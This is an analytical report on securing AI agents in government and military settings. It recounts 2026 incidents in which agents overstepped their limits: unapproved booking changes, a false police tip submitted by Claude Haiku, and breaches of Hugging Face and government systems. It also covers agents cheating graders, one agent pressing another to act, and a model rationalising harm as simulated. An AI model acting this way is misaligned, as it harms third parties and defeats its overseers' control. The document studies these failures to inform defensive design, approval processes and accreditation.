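An assistant can also cause harm when none of the documents it reads are deceptive. In a case ABC News reported in August 2026, a user asked an AI assistant to reserve classes through an Australian gym-booking system. The assistant made changes in the system to book classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step, and the assistant couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets the goal but conflicts with what the user meant.

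Some defences against prompt injection don't help when no attacker has planted an instruction. CaMeL stops untrusted text from adding steps to a plan, but a bad step can also come from the model's own interpretation of the user's request. Suppose an officer asks the headquarters assistant to get fuel by Friday, and the depot has reserved all its stock for other units. If the assistant's account can edit reservations, it might cancel one. Labels that track where data came from wouldn't catch this, because all the data came from trusted sources. Denying the account permission to edit reservations would prevent the cancellation, whatever caused the assistant to attempt it.

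### Claude on government websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed the limits of their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

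In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, although the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content.

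A list of forbidden actions will usually miss something. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default, the browsing tool could not have submitted any form until somebody allowed it. Better instructions alone might not have been enough. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on another government website instead of stopping before that step.

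The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police say they were told on 7 October, while Anthropic says 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic was lucky that the website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. A supply system might not block a request from an officer's valid account.

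Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the company's tests, the new tooling blocked every case in the report. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed. An agency therefore can't use the report to estimate how often an assistant would do something similar.

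Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. The researcher had not asked for a security test. Staff work is full of similar obstacles, such as expired permissions and missing signatures, many of which are meant to make people stop.

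### Agents that reached other organisations' systems

Other test agents went much further beyond their instructions in 2026. Only some of them were meant to have internet access, which matters for deciding what went wrong in each case.

| Test | Was internet access intended? | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security exercises, four incidents | No, a configuration mistake left it on | Real companies' systems and data |
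| OpenAI's security exercises, July 2026 | No, the agents got around the controls | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's example tasks | Yes | A police tip form |

The OpenAI incident is the most serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models working on security exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

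OpenAI's monitoring worked at least in part, but the people reading the alerts did not understand them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI began stopping the runs only after another alert on 19 July.

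The tasks contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating but kept going for days because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check their method. An office assistant could face a milder version of this problem if its operators count only completed tasks as successes, so they should let it report that it couldn't get the fuel.

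Agents also influenced each other. After one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of agents failing to distrust goals from other agents. Although no outsider planted the message, this risk is harder to distinguish from prompt injection once agents can write to each other.

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then accessed a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model entered unrelated accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.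 An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into third-party systems.

Such severe cases appear to be rare. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and found nothing else as severe. But its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access.

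Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately enabled internet access when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, so the connection was not a setup error. In nine runs, the model acted outside the exercise. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

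In a smaller incident in May, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google says the model stopped each time, but the company disclosed the episode only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Bot Mutiny.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a portal run by Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents reached no individual medical records and that officials learned of the breach almost three months later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. For an agency considering an assistant, this case may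 be more worrying than the Hugging Face one, because looking up health spending is ordinary office research.

Some of the reported activity was much less serious. OpenAI agents also visited US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and used Census Bureau data, but the company found that they had read only public information on the commission's sites and changed nothing. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) also reports that Transluce, an outside research lab, found a failed attempt to hack an Education Department website, apparently by OpenAI agents. The department found no effect on its systems. A count of government websites reached would not distinguish this attempted hack from reading a public page.

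### When an agent can break the software around it

An agent can get around permissions that an agency has set correctly. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team had blocked a known route to extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system that the agents had misused. By 8 July agents had got back onto the internet another way, and they then combined several previously unknown flaws to reach further into the company's systems, all without a person directing them to.

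The agents had been assigned to exploit software, and the ones mainly responsible used an exceptional amount of reasoning effort, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an assistant would try this while looking for fuel. But models are quickly getting better at exploiting software. Before April 2025, no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level security tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to take over the institute's simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts at a 32-step attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

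This changes what a permission is worth. A delegated token allows *P* ∩ *G*, the things that the officer may do and that the task grant includes. If an agent can exploit flaws in the surrounding software, it can actually reach

(*P* ∩ *G*) ∪ *F*

where *F* is whatever those flaws open up. Administrators write *P* and *G*, but *F* depends on the quality of the software and on the agent's skill. The headquarters may cap fuel requests at 9,000 litres, but the cap restrains the assistant only if the supply software enforces it against an agent that is good at finding bugs. Replacing a model with a stronger one can therefore enlarge *F* without anyone editing a permission.

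Ordinary maintenance keeps *F* small. A headquarters can install fixes promptly and remove network routes the assistant doesn't need, since the assistant can't exploit a flaw in a system it can't reach, directly or through another machine. Closed networks have fewer routes but often get fixes late.

### Several models under one set of permissions

Models also differ in how often they exceed their instructions. Anthropic built a simulated security exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do so on a real network.

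Such differences matter for a platform like GenAI.mil, which offers several companies' models. In a hypothetical example, three models have the same tools and handle the same number of tasks. If they take improper shortcuts in 1%, 5% and 40% of tasks, the third model accounts for 87% of all the shortcuts. An administrator who gives all three the same permissions must either restrict the first model more than its record warrants or trust the third too much. It makes more sense to grant permissions to a particular model in a particular role, and to review them when the model changes.

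The developer's name is a poor guide to how much a model will overstep, because the models in Anthropic's comparison differed even though they all came from one company. Software that switches a task to a cheaper model without telling the user may therefore be switching to one that oversteps more.

An exercise with no permitted solution gives an assistant more reason to exceed its instructions than most daily work does, so test rates may overstate how often this happens in practice. A low rate isn't complete reassurance either, because a highly capable model may rarely exceed its instructions, but software limits will do less to contain it when it does.

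### Access control or an untrusted model

One reading is that these incidents are ordinary access-control failures. When press reports linked a 2025 outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, the company blamed misconfigured access. McKerchar likewise argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, that these are mainly failures of containment and that long-established security basics still determine the outcome.

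Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope. When its researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that in recent evaluations inside the company's own isolation software, no model broke through the boundary to reach unauthorised outside resources, though some made use of configuration mistakes.

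But Amazon's explanation is compatible with concern about the agent, because excess access determines only what an agent could do, not whether it does it. An unneeded permission may do no harm in a human engineer's account for years, then cause trouble as soon as an agent looks for the quickest way to finish a job.

The other reading is that designers must treat the model as untrusted, even when neither its user nor its documents are malicious. The Hugging Face incident supports this most directly, because the agents got around controls that OpenAI had put in place. Building software that could have stopped them would still mean designing for an agent that may attack its surroundings. The British test also supports this reading. The institute had chosen to connect Mythos 5 to the internet, so an accidental connection can't explain the unsanctioned actions.

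Anthropic itself moved towards the second reading. In July it called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 was reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified carrying on. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

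Anthropic still thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack. The Australian portal case is a reason for some caution about that view, although it involved another company's model.

The second reading is the safer one for designing a government system. It still requires correct permissions, but it doesn't assume that the agent will stay within them. It also affects the design of checks. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on its reasoning that the systems were simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and they can block an action before the tool call runs. At the headquarters, the supply software should likewise check a fuel request against the stock records and the officer's limits, and ignore the assistant's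 justification for an exception.

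## Human approval and how much authority to grant

Software can enforce rules that people can write in advance, such as a 9,000-litre cap on fuel requests. No such rule can settle whether an exercise should go ahead or whether a report is fit to send to an ally, so designers usually let the agent propose these actions but require a person's approval to carry them out.

Human approval can serve as a privilege boundary, like the one between OpenSSH's two processes. The model fills in a fuel request, and the supply software holds it until an officer releases it. This works only if software enforces the boundary. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but her instruction was only text in the model's context. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway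 and didn't stop when she told it to.

The software must also carry out exactly what the person approved. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recommend showing the reviewer the tool, file and recipient that trusted software has recorded, rather than the agent's paraphrase. They also recommend checking again if any of these changes after the review.

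### Forms of approval and the two-person rule

A person can approve each action, approve or forbid a class of actions in advance, or review the record after the agent has acted.

| Form | Headquarters example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The officer approves every fuel request | It takes time, and attention fades |
| Approval by class of action | Administrators allow fuel requests up to 9,000 litres and forbid ammunition requests | The class may include a case nobody thought of |
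| Review afterwards | A supply officer checks the day's requests each evening | It prevents harm only if someone can still undo the action |

Military two-person rules resemble the first form but are much stricter. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to stop a lone person from performing a wrong or unauthorised act on a nuclear weapon. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Each must hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. NIST's glossary definition of *two-person control* adds continuous surveillance.

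An officer who approves an assistant's fuel request sees the finished form but not how the assistant read the mail and chose a quantity, so the officer may not be able to tell if the form is wrong. An officer with an assistant is therefore closer to one person with a fast clerk than to a two-person team. A headquarters that requires two people to release ammunition no longer meets that requirement if it replaces one of them with an assistant.

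*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output. For example, an officer who needs fuel for an exercise is a poor judge of whether an agent's fuel request is too large, so a supply officer would be a better approver.

### Evidence on approval fatigue

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% that August.

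A high acceptance rate for commands doesn't by itself show that users approve them carelessly, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they give more thought to a whole plan than to a single command.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check, in which another model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands however long the session lasted.

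Using both the automated check and the testers would have helped very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an officer who must answer for a fuel order, and 13.6% may underestimate the rate at a headquarters. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss because the stakes did not change.

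The automated check also makes mistakes. In March it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the employee. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. By June, 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

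Some requests look harmless even to an attentive reviewer. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, so nothing in the request itself is wrong.

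Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt. They approved 32.5% when the prompt included the user's original instruction and a full log of events, and 24.2% when it presented the same facts as a statement of their combined consequence. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. Approval of safe requests also fell, from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt to 85.8% with the statement of combined consequence.

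The better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the assembled statement, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take an officer almost two hours, and if the officer did no better than the volunteers, the officer would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

Approving actions by class should reduce the burden of approving each one, but Yan found that people avoid committing themselves. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of these, while those who first wrote a rule for each of four classes blocked only about 40%.

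The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when prompted, approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. They may have assumed that anything their rules referred to them was probably fine. The size of the gap is uncertain because Yan recruited some of this group later instead of assigning everyone at random. Still, "never" rules blocked every unrequested action they covered. An administrator who can commit to a firm yes or no would benefit more from approval by class than a user who keeps choosing "ask".

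Software should not derive approval rules from what people have approved before. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time, so fifty approvals in a row may only mean that the officer was busy.

More effort does not always help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defect as on tasks where people tended to find it. An officer could likewise check a fuel quantity against the exercise plan without noticing that the plan was last year's.

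Some evidence suggests that people adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of judging each step. This kind of oversight suits a long coding session better than a fuel request, which may be complete before anyone interrupts.

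### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The agencies include the US National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. The guidance sorts the risks into five groups and gives a hypothetical example of each.

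| Risk group | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Someone adds a component without review, or old permissions stay in force | A customer-support agent relies on outdated approvals |
| Behaviour | An agent misreads a goal or takes a harmful shortcut | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
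| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand a task back and forth until resources run short, then accept each other's false outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused the result | Several agents handle a payment, and no log explains why it went wrong |

The procurement example shows how risks from different groups combine. Other agents have come to trust the procurement agent's outputs, so an attacker who controls the agent gains that trust as well as the agent's privileges, and the payments set off no alerts. Requiring a person to approve payments would help, but the payment system would have to enforce the requirement, because the attacker might bypass an approval step in the agent's own software.

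The agencies want an agent to prove its identity again before each privileged call, and a central service to decide on each request. High-impact actions should need credentials that the system issues only when they are needed. If an agent starts to behave unusually, the software should automatically restrict its permissions. Agents should also have no write access to their logs.

The agencies advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions, including system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records, before they are carried out. Several agents could jointly approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and a person should also approve it when the stakes are high. But agents that run on similar models may all approve the same mistake.

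The agencies also recommend starting with narrow access, extending it as evaluations justify, and withdrawing it after failures. An agent that is unsure should stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies give much less advice on how to keep that person attentive.

Their overall advice is stricter than any of these measures. Organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and until standards mature they should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

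This guidance is in tension with the Defense Department's agreements, announced the same month, to put eight companies' technology on its networks classified secret and higher, though the two don't flatly contradict each other. The guidance is general advice, and an assistant that only answers questions on a secret network isn't an agent under the agencies' definition. But connecting that assistant to a supply or targeting system would be hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive.

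In July, after the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It still wanted people to approve high-impact or sensitive actions, and it wanted organisations to start with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy.

### Task Force Lexington

The US Army already uses agents for work that seems sensitive. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By August, the command had 17 agent-based and cyber protection "mission elements" searching the Defense Department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

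The task force has about eight to ten people. It trains agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where people check the agents' work and correct mistakes before letting the agents onto the Army's network. The command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in August that people were still responsible for all risk. By October, the task force had planned a team of agents for protecting networks. Eubank said the command treats each agent "just like a human operator", starting with basic permissions and loosening the limits over time, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). He added that none of the agents "have strayed to this point".

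This gradual approach resembles the Five Eyes agencies' advice for rolling out agents. But the clean record covers only a few months, and Eubank did not say how many tasks it included or how the command would detect a lapse. Lapses can go unnoticed for weeks; Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false police tip.

Retraining an agent may change how it behaves, so its earlier record of handling incidents is weaker evidence than a human operator's would be. Copies of an agent can also make the same mistake simultaneously across a network.

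### Project Griffin

With Project Griffin, the Army is trying to respond to intrusions faster than analysts can. The project grew out of an April 2026 exercise in which technology companies and officials considered how to respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once. Eubank said afterwards that the goal could not just be to augment people: "If it is, then we're going to be more behind than we believe" (Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*).

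In August the Army asked industry for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. The Army's sensors produce more data than analysts can process quickly, and the delay creates what Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* calls a "critical window of vulnerability". IRON would read security alerts, separate real threats from false alarms and respond automatically, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic.

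The Army also asked for ways to restrain it. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists confidence thresholds that administrators can adjust, a complete audit trail, an "undo" function and a master switch that stops pending higher-tier actions within seconds. For now, IRON's commands would cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching.

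Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worried that "a bunch of agents roaming around" with weaknesses of their own would leave the Army exposed if adversaries attacked the agents. An agent that can isolate computers could become a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority.

Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions (AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*).

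In late October, the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 applicants for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). An executive at World Wide Technology said the company would work with Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. The awards are for a prototype, so they don't show how much the Army will eventually let agents do alone.

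### When speed justifies acting without approval

The Army's case for speed can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Attacks outpace people.
2. Waiting for approval costs more than an occasional wrong response.
3. People can reverse wrong responses.
4. Tests predict how an agent will behave on the live network.
5. Therefore, agents should respond without waiting for approval.

The Five Eyes agencies' case runs roughly like this:

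1. Agents sometimes act wrongly, whether or not someone has misled them.
2. Current tests cannot reliably predict when they will.
3. The harm depends largely on the privileges they hold.
4. People can catch wrong actions before they take effect.
5. Therefore, agents should hold few privileges, and people should approve high-impact actions.

The premise that attacks outpace people is strongest for network defence, where an automated attack may spread while an analyst is still reading the first alert. In Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says*, Pugh says that people disagree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The argument requires only that attacks move faster than human responders, whichever side AI favours. Payments and most supply requests don't face this time pressure. Some combat orders are urgent, but urgency alone doesn't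 make a wrong order acceptable.

Whether waiting for human approval does more harm than an agent's errors depends on how often the agent is wrong, which can be more often than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a network produces 10,000 alerts a day and ten are real attacks. An agent that recognises 99% of the real attacks and wrongly acts on 1% of the false alarms will isolate about ten computers correctly and 100 by mistake. That may be acceptable if each mistake takes a laptop offline for ten minutes, but not if one cuts off a headquarters during an operation, so the Army has reason to want adjustable thresholds. Delaying a payment by an hour usually costs little, while an error can cost the full amount.

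Some errors can be reversed more fully than others. An administrator can lift a firewall block but can't recover the time people lost while it was in force. A bank may be able to recall a payment if someone notices quickly. A commander can countermand an order but can't undo what a unit has already done. Disclosing a document can't be reversed once the recipient has read it.

Tests only partly predict live behaviour, even for network defence. The Five Eyes agencies note that small changes in wording can alter evaluation results and that agents may behave differently during testing. Even if the test tasks were a random sample of the real ones, an agent would need to complete about 3,000 without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in a thousand. Still, there is much less to predict when an agent chooses among seven defensive functions than when it carries out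 an open-ended task.

| Premise | Blocking traffic or isolating a computer | Orders | Payments | Releasing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events outpace people | Often | Sometimes, in combat | Rarely | Rarely |
| Delay costs more than error | Often, if little depends on the computer | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |
| People can reverse errors | Mostly | Only before anyone acts on the order | Sometimes | No |
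| Tests predict live behaviour | Partly | Weakly | Partly, if limits are fixed | Weakly |

The speed argument therefore applies to quick, narrow and reversible defensive actions. It doesn't extend to issuing orders, paying money or releasing information just because the same agent could do all of them.

The agencies' argument has a weak premise too. If approvers catch only a small share of wrong actions, approval adds delay without much protection. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *r* the share of wrong actions the approver catches, *E* the harm from a wrong action and *D* the harm from delaying a correct one. Approval prevents more harm than it causes if

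*p* × *r* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

In a hypothetical example, a large fuel request has a 1% chance of being wrong, an error would cause 1,000 units of harm, and the delay for approval would cause 1 unit. An approver who catches half the errors prevents an average of 5 units of harm per request, so approval is worth the delay. A tired approver who catches only 5% of errors prevents an average of 0.5 units, which is less than the harm the delay causes.

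Evidence of approval fatigue strengthens the case for granting the agent less authority. It doesn't show that the agent should act without approval, because its errors would still cause an average loss of 10 units per request. If harm is proportional to quantity, a limit one tenth as high would cut this average to 1, whether or not the approver was paying attention.

For the headquarters assistant, administrators could allow mail reading and reviewed document searches as a class. Fuel requests up to 9,000 litres could also go through without individual approval, but the depot would hold each one for an hour so that a supply officer reviewing it afterwards could still cancel a bad request before the truck left.

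The supply officer would have to approve larger fuel requests and all ammunition requests beforehand. The form should show the quantity, the document it came from and that document's date. Only people would issue orders or send documents outside the headquarters.

If this leaves the supply officer with three or four decisions a day, each has a reasonable chance of getting proper attention. The headquarters could check by occasionally inserting false requests that the supply system would never fill, as Anthropic did with its testers' prompts, and counting how many the officer catches.

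## What accreditation certifies about an assistant

Before the headquarters can switch on its assistant, a government official has to accept the risk of running it. This formal acceptance is called accreditation. In the United States, it takes the form of a signed authorization to operate (ATO), which every federal system should have.

### How a system gets permission to run

US agencies follow versions of NIST's Risk Management Framework. (NIST also has an AI Risk Management Framework, but that is voluntary guidance and doesn't lead to an ATO.) After some preparation, such as settling who is responsible for what, there are six steps:

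1. The system's owner categorises it by the harm that would follow if its information leaked, became inaccurate or became unavailable. Each kind of harm gets a rating of low, moderate or high.
2. The owner selects controls from NIST's catalogue to match the ratings. Least privilege and separation of duties are two of them, among hundreds on matters such as encryption, backups and staff screening.
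3. Engineers implement the controls and describe them in a security plan.
4. Assessors test whether the controls work as described and report the ones that don't.
5. An authorizing official grants the ATO, grants it with conditions, or refuses.
6. Staff monitor the system for as long as it runs and report changes that could alter the risk.

The authorizing official is a senior government employee. Contractors can test the system but can't sign the authorization. The official receives the security plan, the assessors' report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk to the organisation and to people outside it, judging that the system is worth that risk.

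A system with an authorization to operate (ATO) can therefore still have serious known faults. The authorizing official can also decline to accept the risk. Gabriele Chiulli was responsible for authorizing the Army's NGC2 prototype, so the 2025 memo that called it "very high risk" was an ordinary part of the process, though unusually blunt.

### What each authorization covers

Companies and officials use the word "authorized" for at least three different decisions.

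| Decision | Who makes it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorization | A government-wide programme in the General Services Administration, working with agencies | The security of a commercial cloud service, for any agency to reuse | Whether a particular agency should use the service, and for what |
| Provisional authorization at an Impact Level | DISA | The cloud service, measured against the military's extra requirements for that level | What an office builds on the service |
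| Authorization to operate | The authorizing official for the system | One system, with its settings, users and connections | Later changes, unless somebody reports them |

Reusing the first two saves much work, because the headquarters can rely on DISA's review of a cloud instead of inspecting the locks at the data centre itself. But it can't reuse a decision about which mailboxes its own assistant may read, because nobody has made that decision yet.

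The news site Defense One reported that ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil in August after months of security testing for unclassified work. If an office later connected the same model to a supply system, it would in effect be running a different system from the one the department tested.

Two further sets of rules matter for classified systems. CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, changes how owners categorise a system and select its controls. Under the ordinary civilian rules, the highest of the three ratings sets the overall category:

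category = max(*confidentiality*, *integrity*, *availability*)

Suppose a civilian agency rates its assistant high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, which makes the overall category high. The agency then adds a payment tool, which raises the integrity rating to high because a wrong entry can now move money. The overall category is still high, so it doesn't reflect the authority the assistant has gained.

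CNSSI 1253 keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate and matches controls to each. Adding a tool that raises the assistant's integrity rating would move it from high-moderate-moderate to high-high-moderate and bring in more integrity controls. This is an advantage for assistants with tools, provided that somebody repeats the categorisation when a tool is added.

Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2008, requires intelligence agencies to weigh a system's risk against the needs of the mission and encourages them to accept one another's accreditations instead of repeating the tests. Reusing an accreditation works well for a mail server, which does much the same job everywhere. But an assistant might only search documents in one agency and send messages in another, so the second agency should compare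 the assistant's tools in both settings before it relies on the first agency's accreditation.

### "It is accredited at IL5, so it is safe to connect to our tools"

Somebody at the headquarters could easily say this, and it sounds reasonable. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Officials have accredited the assistant at Impact Level 5.
2. They examined everything that could make it unsafe, including how the model behaves.
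3. Their findings still hold once the assistant has our tools.
4. Their findings still hold when the vendor replaces the model.
5. The risk they accepted is one that we would accept too.
6. Therefore, the assistant is safe to connect.

Accreditation often covers only the cloud service. A provisional authorization at level 5 allows the service to host sensitive unclassified data, but it doesn't mean that an official has approved the assistant built on it. The headquarters should therefore ask to see the assistant's authorization to operate (ATO) and check which tools it lists.

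Assessors check where the system runs, how it encrypts data, who can administer it and whether its settings match the plan. These checks make it much harder for an outsider to copy the officer's mailbox from the provider's disks, but they don't make the model less likely to obey an instruction in an email. That can happen even when all the data is encrypted and every account is configured correctly.

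The framework does not stop assessors from testing the model as well, but it is hard to know what result to require. An assessor can check whether encryption meets a published standard, whereas resistance to prompt injection is a rate that depends on the attacker. Claude Opus 5 looked nearly immune to one automated attacker, but a better-trained one succeeded in most attempts. An assessor would have to choose the attacker, the scenarios and the acceptable rate, and NIST has not yet published controls for assistants that would help.

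The rules cover new tools, the third premise, better than their reputation suggests. CM-4, a control in NIST's catalogue, requires an organisation to analyse the security effects of a change before making it. Another control, CA-3, requires it to approve and document exchanges of information with other systems. An office that follows both will at least review the supply tool before connecting it.

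Accreditation may miss the risk of connecting an assistant to a supply system. The assistant may have an authorization to operate (ATO) that its assessors recommended when it could only read, and the supply system may have another from a time when only people filled in its forms. Both assessments can be sound even though neither team considered that text from strangers could reach a system that sends out fuel. Somebody also has to judge whether connecting the two is a significant enough change to need a new authorization.

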